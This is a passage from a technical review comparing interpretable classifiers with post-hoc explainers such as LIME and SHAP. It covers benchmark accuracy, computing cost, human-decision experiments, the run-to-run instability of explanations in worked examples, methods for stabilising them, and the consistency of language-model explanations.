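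These rankings mix classification with predicting numbers, but *TabAbax* also reports results for a separate collection of 98 classification datasets. The order is similar, with Kumo-Tabular at 1,405 points, CatBoost (another form of boosted trees) at 1,169 and the linear model at 949. The 220-point difference between the last two still implies that the linear model should beat CatBoost on more than one dataset in five.

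EBM can beat boosted trees when the task is to predict a number. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM had an average rank of about 2.3 and XGBoost 3.3, where lower is better. TabPFN, a foundation model, came first with 1.6. The paper also used a foundation model to choose which pairs of features EBM should consider, so a black box can help build a better interpretable model.

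An average accuracy gap is therefore only a rough guide to the gap someone choosing a classifier will find on their own data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and tested whether a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and how nearly linear it is, could predict which method would do best. They could when the task was to predict a number, but not for the 79 classification datasets, where no interpretable method was consistently ahead. The study left out black boxes, so it doesn't measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. But its results imply that one interpretable classifier being less accurate than a black box doesn't show that interpretability reduces accuracy on that task, because another interpretable classifier might have done as well as the black box.

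### Computing time

The number of times an explainer has to run the classifier largely determines what an explanation costs. For LIME it is the number of variations, such as the 5,000 in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' timing tests. For Kernel SHAP it is

queries per explanation ≈ combinations of features × background records

Hwang and colleagues ran one of their credit tests with ten features, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 100 background records. This required about 102,400 queries for each applicant, or around 920 million for all 9,000. At more than 10,000 queries a second, a single run took about 24 hours on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics processor.

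Each explanation takes proportionally longer to compute when the classifier is slower. *TabArena* reports how long various models take to predict 1,000 cases. Multiplying the time per prediction by the number of predictions an explanation needs gives a rough estimate of its computing time.

| Classifier | 1,000 predictions | LIME, 5,000 queries | SHAP, 102,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.08 s | 0.4 s | 8 s |
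| LightGBM, tuned | 0.33 s | 1.7 s | 34 s |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 1.48 s | 7 s | 2.5 min |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model), tuned and combined | 21.44 s | 1.8 min | 37 min |

These times are estimates, and the real ones will depend on the hardware and on how many queries run at once. The models are from 2025, and newer ones can be much faster. *TabPFN-3.5* reports beating a rival foundation model in a tenth of the running time. Still, the table weakens the argument that post-hoc explanation has no drawbacks. Foundation models have the largest accuracy advantage over interpretable models, but some are so slow that a model-agnostic explainer would take minutes per case. The wait could be even longer with a language model that classifies text. If each call took one second and the calls ran one after another, LIME's 5,000 variations of a single post would take 83 minutes.

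*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) says that the open-source versions of LIME and SHAP do not scale well and that many organisations have been unable to produce explanations quickly enough to use them. It adds that many methods for describing a classifier's overall behaviour first need an explanation of every case in the data. It is a position paper and gives no timings to support these claims, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above.

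#### Faster estimators

One way to save time is to replace a model-agnostic method with one designed for a specific type of model. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate SHAP values directly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that it does so exactly and efficiently, even for large collections of trees such as random forests and XGBoost. For those classifiers, it avoids most of the computation shown in the last column of the table. A bank that switched to a foundation model could no longer use Tree SHAP and would have to go back to sampling or use a method designed for neural networks.

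Using less background data also reduces computing time. In the credit test, the full training set has about 36,000 records. Using all of them would take 360 times as many queries as using 100, or close to an hour per applicant at the same speed, so some reduction is unavoidable in practice. Taking 100 records at random is simple, but the result changes with the draw. K-Means sorts the records into clusters and uses a representative point for each, weighted by the cluster's size. Hwang and colleagues found that this made SHAP's results much steadier from run to run.

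The steadier results were further from those obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features with K-Means differed from the full-data top three by more than a set threshold in 89% of comparisons. This happened in 6% of comparisons with randomly drawn records, and in 16% with a third method, which picks a small set of real records to resemble the whole dataset. A different background defines different Shapley values, so K-Means isn't necessarily wrong here. But a loan applicant who gets the same reasons on every run would naturally assume that they are more accurate, which this test doesn't support.

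Reducing the number of feature combinations also saves time, at the price of more variation between runs.

#### The cost of training an interpretable model

Interpretable models also take computing time, mostly during training. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". For example, finding the best short decision tree means searching through a huge number of possible trees, while the usual method just picks the best split at each step. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, the average tuning time across datasets was 8 seconds for LightGBM, 21 for EBM and 126 for RuleFit. It was 7 seconds for the compact IAIML-R, so a short model isn't always slow to train. In the tests of the conditional additive model described above, fitting it took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 4 for EBM.

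These amounts are small compared with the computing time needed to explain many predictions. RuleFit's extra two minutes of tuning equal the time SHAP needed for about a dozen applicants in Hwang and colleagues' test, although the comparison is rough because the hardware and data were different. Each version of a model is trained once, but a post-hoc explainer has to run again for every new case. A model that someone can read directly needs no further computation to explain a decision, so for a lender with thousands of applicants it will usually take less computing time overall, unless the alternative is a set of trees that Tree SHAP can handle.

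### The accuracy of people's decisions

Suppose a two-way classifier is right in a share a of cases. A person follows a share r of its right predictions and a share w of its wrong ones. The person's accuracy is then

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

An explanation doesn't change the classifier's accuracy (a), but it can change how often people follow its correct predictions (r) and its wrong ones (w). Ideally r goes up and w goes down, because the explanation helps people recognise which predictions are sound. If it only makes people more compliant, so that r and w both rise by five points, the person's accuracy rises by four points with a classifier that is right 90% of the time, but by less than one point with a classifier that is right 58% of the time. An experiment can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even if they only persuaded people to agree with a good classifier. Similarly,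 if unstable explanations make people five points less willing to follow the 90% classifier, whether it is right or wrong, people's decisions become four points less accurate.

To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to report results separately for right and wrong predictions. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, did this with 274 people, who each tried to identify the species of bird in 12 photographs. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestions were right for 7 of the 12 photographs, about as often as people working alone in trial runs. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the suggestion alone, with a SHAP explanation highlighting parts of the image, with two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or with both.

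| Shown with the suggestion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switched to a right suggestion | Kept a right answer against a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The fourth column covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the last column covers the reverse. People who saw SHAP explanations were slightly less likely both to accept good advice and to resist bad advice than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. Overall, they improved by 4.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the suggestion-only group.

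Casolin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of SHAP compared with no explanation, so these results don't establish that SHAP made decisions worse. If the four groups were about equal in size, with roughly 68 people in each, the margin of error on the difference in final accuracy would be about six points, and the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of seven points to a gain of almost five. For the difference in improvement, which accounts for people's starting accuracy, the range would be from a loss of about six and a half points to no loss. The experiment provides no evidence that SHAP helps, and it is too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

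The separate columns are needed because similar photographs made almost no difference to final accuracy but did change how people responded to the AI's suggestions. People who saw photographs, with or without SHAP, were significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong than people who saw no explanation. They were also significantly more likely to accept a right suggestion than people who saw only SHAP. The two effects roughly cancelled out in this test, where the AI was wrong in 5 cases out of 12. With a more accurate AI, being more willing to accept suggestions would have mattered more.

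This experiment has other limits as evidence about LIME and SHAP in practice. Casolin and colleagues used a version of SHAP that relies on the network's internal workings, so it isn't model-agnostic. The participants were mainly psychology students and online workers, some of whom earned a bonus of five cents for each correct answer. They had little reason to study an explanation closely, and a loan officer might have more. Casolin and colleagues cite a series of five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when they were easy enough to understand, and people used explanations more when good performance paid more.

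Results elsewhere are mixed. Casolin and colleagues report that Schemmer and colleagues found that, in a two-way text classification task, explanations highlighting features made people more likely to switch to right suggestions but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Cabitza and colleagues reanalysed four of their own earlier studies and found that explanations led people to abandon right answers for wrong suggestions more often. The tasks differ in subject and in the number of possible answers, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict. In all these studies, explanations rarely helped people catch the classifier's errors, which is the main thing a loan officer would want them to do.

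All of these experiments compare a classifier with explanations to the same classifier without them, so they can't show whether an interpretable model would have led to better decisions. Bell and colleagues came closer to that comparison, but they tested how well people understood the models, not what they decided. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools for one task and 168 who worked in real estate for the other. Each person used one black-box model and one interpretable model. For each model, they had to predict its output for a particular student or house, and then name the feature that had the most influence on the model's output overall.

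On average, people did no better with the interpretable models than with the black box, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top, or one at the bottom, was the most important, despite instructions to the contrary. People were best at predicting a model's output when it was the black box, with SHAP explanations if they were judging houses but without them if they were judging students.

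This weakens the case for giving up accuracy to get a readable model, because reading it may not help people much. But the black box in this part of the study was the random forest, not XGBoost, which had the seven-point lead on houses. Bell and colleagues also say the second task confused some participants, who picked the most important feature for the case in front of them instead of the most important one overall. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion from their own counterintuitive results, recommending that developers of interpretable models test them on users instead of relying on intuition.

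## Why explanations vary between runs, and by how much

Rerunning an explainer on the same classifier and input can change the explanation only if the explainer samples at random. LIME samples variations of the input, and SHAP samples combinations of features and background records. The differences this sampling causes shrink as the number of samples grows. More samples don't remove differences that come from a choice about what to compute, such as how large an area around the input LIME covers.

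### Random variations in LIME

Instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025). *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) attributes this instability to LIME drawing new points around the input on every call, which can change the coefficients.

LIME has a second random step when it explains decisions based on tables of figures. It sorts a figure such as income into ranges and makes up new applicants by picking a range for each of them. The classifier needs an exact income, so LIME then draws one at random from within the range. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that this adds to the randomness. Text doesn't need this second step, because a word is either in the post or not.

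Feature selection makes the differences more visible. LIME usually reports only the few features that Lasso picks, so slightly different data can cause one feature to replace another instead of just changing its weight. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) adds that Lasso tends to select irrelevant features early, which makes such replacements more likely.

For text classifiers, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that changing the number of variations from the default of 5,000 made explanations 16% to 28.5% less similar to the default ones on average. The differences were larger for longer documents and levelled off as the number of variations rose, as expected from random error.

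LIME's explanations also change systematically with its settings. One setting is the reference value that replaces whatever LIME removes, such as the grey that covers an image patch. *GLIME* (2023) found that explanations with different reference values had noticeably different top features even with more than 2,000 samples. Each reference value defines a different comparison, so the explanations need not agree however many samples LIME uses.

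### Sampled combinations and background records in SHAP

By default, the official version of Kernel SHAP can try every combination of up to 11 features, according to *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021). With more features, it has to sample. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) shows how the sampling works with 15 features and a limit of 1,200 combinations, which it sorts into layers. Layer 1 has the 30 combinations with one feature present or one missing, layer 2 has the 210 with two present or two missing, and so on up to layer 7.

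Kernel SHAP starts with the low layers because their combinations carry more weight in the regression. It uses all 240 combinations in the first two layers and draws the other 960 at random from the 32,526 in the higher layers. Kelodjou and colleagues believe this random draw is the main cause of Kernel SHAP's instability. In one example, they explained the classification of a single dry bean three times, asking for four features each time, and did not get the same four every time.

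The other source of variation is the background records. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) ran SHAP 100 times with 100 background records and 100 times with 1,000. The explanations fluctuated less with 1,000 records. SHAP also ranked the most and least important features more reliably than those in the middle.

If SHAP draws 100 background records at random from the training data, drawing more brings the result closer to the one for the full training data. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes Kernel SHAP's values as implicit comparisons with the background, and proposes choosing background records for which the model gives a particular output. Comparing Alice with successful applicants answers a different question from comparing her with all applicants, so the results can differ however many records SHAP uses.

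| What differs between two explanations | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|
| LIME's random variations of the input | Difference shrinks |
| SHAP's random combinations of features | Difference shrinks, and vanishes once SHAP tries them all |
| SHAP's random background records | Difference shrinks, and vanishes once SHAP uses the whole dataset |
| Width of LIME's neighbourhood, or its reference value | None |
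| Population from which SHAP takes its background | None |
| The classifier, because someone retrained it | None |

### How often two features change places

Suppose the true attribution is 0.10 for income and 0.08 for debt. The explainer estimates each by averaging random samples, whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 samples per estimate, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028.

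The true difference is 0.02, which is 0.71 standard deviations above zero. Under a normal distribution, the estimated difference falls below zero in about 24% of runs, and those runs rank debt ahead of income. Two runs rank different features first when exactly one of them gets the order wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 36%.

In general, if Δ is the gap between the true attributions and σ the standard deviation per sample,

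probability of the wrong order = Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to other cases.

| True attributions | Samples | Second feature comes first | Two runs disagree on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.08 | 100 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.10 and 0.08 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.10 and 0.09 | 1,000 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | any number | 50% | 50% |

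When the difference in importance between two features is half as large, the explainer needs four times as many samples to rank them as reliably. If the features matter equally, no number of samples will settle their order, and naming either as the main reason is arbitrary.

Real errors are not usually independent, because the explainer uses the same samples for both features. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar formula for LIME that accounts for this dependence. If the two errors tend to rise and fall together, they partly cancel in the difference, and the features change places less often than in the table.

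### How unstable LIME is in practice

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew which features mattered. A decision tree divided the data into six groups, and within each group three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point from each group and ran LIME 100 times on each point, recording the top three features each time.

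LIME did not always pick the same features in each run. It also tended to pick the three features that sorted points into groups, even where other features determined the label within the group. For one point, Zhang and colleagues shrank LIME's neighbourhood to a tenth of its width, and LIME then picked the right features. More samples at the original width would presumably have made the explanation vary less between runs without correcting it.

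The same study shows that LIME's explanations can be quite stable between runs. One classifier distinguished posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For another post, most of the words it selected were uninformative.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate the risk categories of COMPAS, the tool in Rudin's example. LIME picked nearly the same features, including race and age, over 50 runs for each of two defendants. Zhang and colleagues considered the explanations trustworthy because of this consistency across runs and defendants. That consistency is good evidence about the random forest, but COMPAS itself could produce similar scores without using race, which was Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis.

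Other classifiers give much worse results. Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network to predict sepsis from 25 measurements of a patient over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. They compared the top five features from 20 runs using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of features on both lists / number of features on either list

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. It averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five features that share two have an index of 2/8, or 0.25, so a typical pair of runs agreed on about two features at most. LIME used only 1,000 variations here, a fifth of the usual default.

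*SLICE* reports that an image patch can change in both rank and sign between runs, so the same patch may count towards a label in one explanation and against it in the next.

### Is SHAP steadier than LIME?

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF, a software framework that measures stability by explaining the same input 50 times and averaging the Jaccard index over pairs of explanations. The study applied it to 100 inputs from each of four datasets, with six types of classifier.

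On a drug-use dataset with 10 features, SHAP gave the same features every time, while LIME was highly stable only for the linear and logistic classifiers. On the other three datasets, with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP had to sample combinations of features and was unstable too. Its average stability score was slightly higher than LIME's, but *To trust or not to trust an explanation* concludes that SHAP is not more stable in general.

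Among the classifiers tested, neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest to explain consistently. In further tests with neural networks, explanations tended to become less stable as the networks became more nonlinear, though the decline was irregular. Explanations were about as stable for wrong predictions as for right ones, so users can't treat a stable explanation as a sign that the prediction is correct.

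LEAF's measure compares only which features are listed, so two explanations with the same four features in opposite orders get a perfect score. SHAP's perfect score on the drug data depends on using the same background sample in every run. With 10 features, SHAP can evaluate every combination, but a new random background sample would still change the result.

### The 2026 study of SHAP

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, by Hwang and colleagues, tests what happens when the background records change. It uses one random seed to train the classifier and another to draw the background records. Hwang and colleagues fixed one seed and tried five values of the other, which gave five explanations for each person and ten pairs to compare. This separates the instability caused by rerunning SHAP from the effects of retraining the classifier, although the second seed doesn't control all of SHAP's internal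 sampling when SHAP can't try every combination of features.

The experiments used four datasets and five types of classifier, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The results below are for FT-Transformer with 100 randomly drawn background records. The last two columns give the share of pairs of runs that differed in their top three features and in their top feature, respectively.

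| Dataset | Features | Records | Top three differ | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 988 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 392 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 45,960 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 45,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

On three of the datasets, the top three features differed in about a quarter of the pairs or slightly more. Where Hwang and colleagues reported the leading feature for these datasets, it usually stayed the same. The leading feature was much less stable on Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious payment problems within two years. It changed at least once across the five runs for 67.7% of applicants. SHAP evaluated all 1,024 combinations of that dataset's ten features, so the background records alone caused the variation.

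One possible reason is that only 6.7% of the people in that dataset had payment problems. The classifier gives most applicants a low risk, so SHAP has little to divide among the features, and several may get small and nearly equal shares. Slight errors can then change their order, as in the worked example. Hwang and colleagues found small average attributions for several features, which fits this account, but they did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features for individual applicants.

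#### Why a small distance can hide a different ranking

Hwang and colleagues also measured the numerical distance between explanations by squaring the change in each feature's attribution, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. If income's attribution falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and debt's rises from 0.08 to 0.10, debt replaces income as the main reason, but the distance is only √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028.

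The distance between two explanations can be small even when their top three features are completely different. Suppose three features each have an attribution of 0.05 and three others each have 0.04. If the two groups swap values, each of the six attributions changes by 0.01 and the distance is about 0.024, but the old and new top threes share no features. Anyone who sees only the top three would think the explanation had changed entirely.

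To decide what counts as a large distance, the study compares it with the distance between two partly random explanations. Each of these divides a total attribution T among d features, with an average share ρ going to the top r features. The typical distance between them is the square root of

[2T² / (κ + 1)] × [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)]

where a higher κ keeps the random shares closer to their averages. Hwang and colleagues set T to 0.4, tried several values of ρ and κ, and used the lowest result as their threshold. For ten features, that threshold is about 0.125, far above the distances in the two examples.

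The explanations looked stable by this measure because the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset, including Give Me Some Credit.

For the top three features, the baseline compares two noisy copies of the same ranking. The resulting threshold is lower than the smallest possible change, one feature replacing another. Exceeding it therefore means only that the two top threes differ, not that they differ as much as random ones would.

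This makes the contrast between 0% and 49% less informative than it looks, because the ranking threshold is much easier to exceed. If an applicant's attributions add up to far less than 0.4, the distance could stay below its threshold even if every feature changed rank. The figures for the leading feature are stronger evidence of instability because they involve no threshold.

A third measure, rank-biased overlap, compares whole rankings and gives more weight to the top features. For three of the classifiers on Give Me Some Credit, only 23% to 42% of pairs scored above the random baseline, so the disagreement extended beyond which feature came third.

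#### High-confidence predictions and the case of Alice

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 40% and 60%) than for confident ones (at least 90% or at most 10%). But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the reverse was true for several classifiers, possibly because the attributions behind confident low-risk predictions are so small and close together.

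Alice's refusal is a high-confidence case, with a predicted probability of 94% that she is a bad risk. Her five explanations were as follows.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
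| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs. Her existing credit lines ranked second in one run and eleventh in another, a much larger change than two closely ranked features swapping places.

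Alice is an extreme example, however. The study's random rankings would disagree at least as much as her five explanations do 0.2% of the time, compared with 68% for the median applicant in the same dataset. The median applicant also had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs. Most people in Alice's position would therefore get largely the same main reasons if the bank ran SHAP again.

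Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting a table like hers instead of a single run, so that people can see which reasons are stable.

#### Retraining compared with rerunning

The explanations also changed when Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed instead. Retraining generally changed them more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. This is plausible, since classifiers trained on a few hundred records are likely to differ more from one another than classifiers trained on tens of thousands.

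More samples can reduce the differences between reruns of an explainer, but two retrained classifiers may actually rely on different features, even if they make the same prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore don't require explanations of different models to match. If a bank's explanations change after every retraining, the problem may be that its data can't determine which of several equally accurate classifiers to use, and a more stable explainer wouldn't help.

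### Ways to make explanations steadier

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed so that the explainer draws the same samples every time. *Explainability Fact Sheets* suggests this as one way to make LIME consistent. A fixed seed makes an explanation reproducible, which is useful for an audit, but no more accurate. In the worked example with 100 samples, a bank that fixed its seed would name the same leading feature on every rerun, but that feature would still have a 24% chance of being the wrong one.

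#### More samples

More samples reduce the error itself. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, works out how many LIME needs. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares it with the runner-up and estimates the probability p that a new set of samples would reverse their order. If p is above the chosen limit α, S-LIME increases the number of samples from n to

n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)²

where z_p is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p. If p is 16% with 1,000 samples and the limit is 5%, for instance, S-LIME needs about 2,700 samples. The table shows the average Jaccard index for the top five features over 20 runs.

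| Case | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 0.18 | 0.78 |

S-LIME could use up to 10,000 samples for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis, while LIME used 1,000 for each. Without a cap, S-LIME would keep sampling forever when two features were equally important.

Zhou and colleagues say that S-LIME addresses only sampling error, because other sources of variation depend on design choices. They also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit the sepsis network, in which case S-LIME would give a stable but poor explanation.

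*BayLIME* (2020) notes that a larger sample, which requires more queries, may be impractical when an application needs a quick response. Averaging several runs doesn't avoid the extra queries. In the worked example, the average of ten runs with 100 samples each is exactly as reliable as one run with 1,000.

*Addressing Stability in Classifier Explanations* (He, Baratalipour and Samiei, 2021) reports that averaging the model's output while varying only some of the features effectively reduces SHAP's instability. Kelodjou and colleagues keep the number of combinations the same but choose them differently. With 15 features and a limit of 1,200, their method uses all 910 combinations in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. With a limit of 1,150, it draws none at random, so the combinations are identical on every run.

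Kelodjou and colleagues also propose using layer 1 alone, which needs only 30 combinations for 15 features. This is fast and doesn't choose combinations at random. They describe the result both as an approximation of SHAP values and as an attribution method in its own right, and they prove that it keeps the main properties of methods based on game theory.

Hwang and colleagues tested how much larger backgrounds reduce SHAP's variation between runs. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records and every combination of features eliminated the variation. On German Credit, using all 790 training records still left different top threes in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks, where SHAP could try only 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%, but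 required sixteen times as many queries.

#### Deterministic LIME

Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, remove the random step altogether. Their method uses real training records instead of made-up variations.

1. It sorts the training records into clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups.
2. It finds the training record closest to the patient whose prediction it has to explain, and selects the cluster that contains this record.
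3. It fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions for the records in that cluster.
4. It reports the coefficients as the explanation.

Zafar and Khan compared DLIME with LIME on one randomly chosen patient from each of three medical datasets, running each method ten times. The table gives LIME's average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) as a percentage.

| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
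|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Liver disease | 17.9% | 55.0% |
| Hepatitis | 16.5% | 39.0% |

DLIME's distance was zero in all six cases because the method has no random step, so this doesn't show that its explanations are good. The hepatitis data is a worrying case, with about 20 features but only 80 usable patients, 64 of them used for training. Zafar and Khan used two clusters, so if these were equal in size, DLIME fitted its model to 32 patients, while LIME used 5,000 variations. Half of the training patients is also a very broad neighbourhood for explaining a single prediction.

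*OptiLIME* (2020) makes the related criticism that this approach may approximate the classifier badly where there are few training points. Zhou and colleagues add that the approach needs access to the training data, while LIME can often work without it.

Zafar and Khan's later paper, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), also tested quality. On ten of twelve datasets, DLIME or a version of it that uses decision trees matched or beat the alternatives, including LIME. LIME did best on one artificial dataset, and a DLIME variant with a different clustering method did best on another.

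Zafar and Khan measured an explanation's quality by how closely its coefficients matched those of a logistic regression. This is a reasonable check for a simple model, but it doesn't show how well DLIME explains the neural networks and random forests for which people need it. They say it is still an open question which of two different explanations is more accurate.

#### Clustered background data

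Using K-Means cluster centres as background data saves computing time and makes SHAP explanations vary less between runs, but the results then differ from those computed with the full training data. A cluster centre may not match any real person, so the classifier may have to assess combinations of figures that no applicant has.

Hwang and colleagues found this drift with every classifier type they tested on Give Me Some Credit. The average numerical distance from the full-data explanation was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the classifier, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random records. Between 78% and 90% of K-Means explanations had a different top three from the full-data explanation.

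The figures for neural networks are less certain because the attributions from the full-data runs and the other runs sometimes added up to different predictions for the same person. The largest such difference for FT-Transformer on this dataset was 0.22. The decision tree didn't have this problem, and its explanations drifted just as clearly.

CTE, which picks real records to resemble the whole dataset, was a compromise in some settings. With FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%. On German Credit and Diabetes, it did slightly worse than choosing records at random.

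### Language models that give the same reason for opposite answers

An explanation can be the same on every run and still fail to explain why the classifier chose one answer over the other. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) proposes a test for this: if two retrained classifiers make opposite predictions for the same input, their explanations should differ.

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. In their opening example, GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was truthful and then why it was deceptive. Both times it cited the review's very positive language. Each explanation sounds plausible alone, but a reason given for both answers can't justify choosing one over the other.

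Their measure of consistency compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the explanation. If a is the model's answer,

consistency = log [P(a with explanation) / P(other answer with explanation)] − log [P(a) / P(other answer)]

Suppose the model gives "deceptive" a probability of 80%. If adding the explanation raises this to 90%, the score is log(9) − log(4), or about 0.8. If it lowers the probability to 60%, the score is about −1, so the explanation is evidence against the answer it is supposed to justify.

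Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5, three fairly small and now outdated models, on hotel and product reviews. The score was negative for 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's.

The test itself may explain part of this. Zhao and Daumé had first trained the models to classify reviews without explanations. A model that is already nearly certain has little room to become more confident, and unfamiliar extra text could lower its confidence regardless of its content. The scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Zhao and Daumé ranked the same explanations using different prompts, the correlations between the rankings were only moderate to strong.

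They then trained each model to prefer its own high-scoring explanations. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points across the three models and two datasets, though three of the six averages remained below zero. The training produced a separate model for writing explanations, so it didn't change the classifier's predictions.

To check whether the new explanations were also more faithful, Zhao and Daumé used them to train other models to imitate the classifier. These models scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher, out of 100, than models trained with the old explanations. The new explanations seem to contain more information about how the classifier decides, but the test is indirect and covers a whole set of explanations rather than any single one. Zhao and Daumé treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An explanation can support the right answer and still give reasons the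 classifier never used.

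## Experiments in which the explanation changes and users' trust is measured

Three experiments come close to testing how people react when an explanation changes. Each changed the reasons people saw and then measured their trust, and two kept the classifier's predictions identical for everyone. None showed people two runs of an explainer on the same classifier and the same input, which is what happened with Alice's loan application, so their results apply to her case only indirectly.

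### Different reasons after an announced update

Wang and Yin (2023) ran the largest of the three experiments, reported in *Watch Out for Updates*. Their participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 30 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the classifier's prediction with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The explanation highlighted the two features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, according to SHAP.

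After 15 cases, Wang and Yin told participants that the model was updating. Participants filled in a questionnaire while they waited, then did the other 15 cases with one of three retrained classifiers, assigned at random. On these cases, all three classifiers made the same predictions as the original. They differed only in how many of the original's top two features still appeared in their explanations. Both features remained in the high-similarity group, usually about one in the medium-similarity group, and almost none in the low-similarity group.

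One version of the experiment was about judging whether mushrooms were poisonous from features such as cap texture and gill spacing. Few people know much about this, so they could notice that the reasons had changed but could not tell whether the new ones were better. Two further versions were about whether borrowers would default on a loan, which people feel more able to judge. In a pilot study, 184 people had rated the relevance of 13 facts about loan applications. They rated the loan amount, income and credit score highest, and the applicant's state, the month of the loan and the month of the first credit account lowest. In one loan version the reasons changed from irrelevant to relevant facts, and in the other from relevant to irrelevant ones.

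| Experiment | Valid participants | Change in the reasons | Top-two features kept (high, medium, low similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | Hard for participants to judge | 100%, 60%, 10% |
| Loans, improving reasons | 394 | From irrelevant to relevant | 100%, 50%, 7% |
| Loans, worsening reasons | 412 | From relevant to irrelevant | 100%, 50%, 3% |

The explanations changed because Wang and Yin retrained the classifier. For example, to produce explanations in which the mushroom's cap seldom appeared, they trained it mostly on mushrooms with smooth caps, so that the cap gave it little information. The treatment is therefore an update change, and participants who concluded that the classifier now relied on different evidence were right. Two differing runs of SHAP on the same classifier would not justify that conclusion, because the classifier would not have changed.

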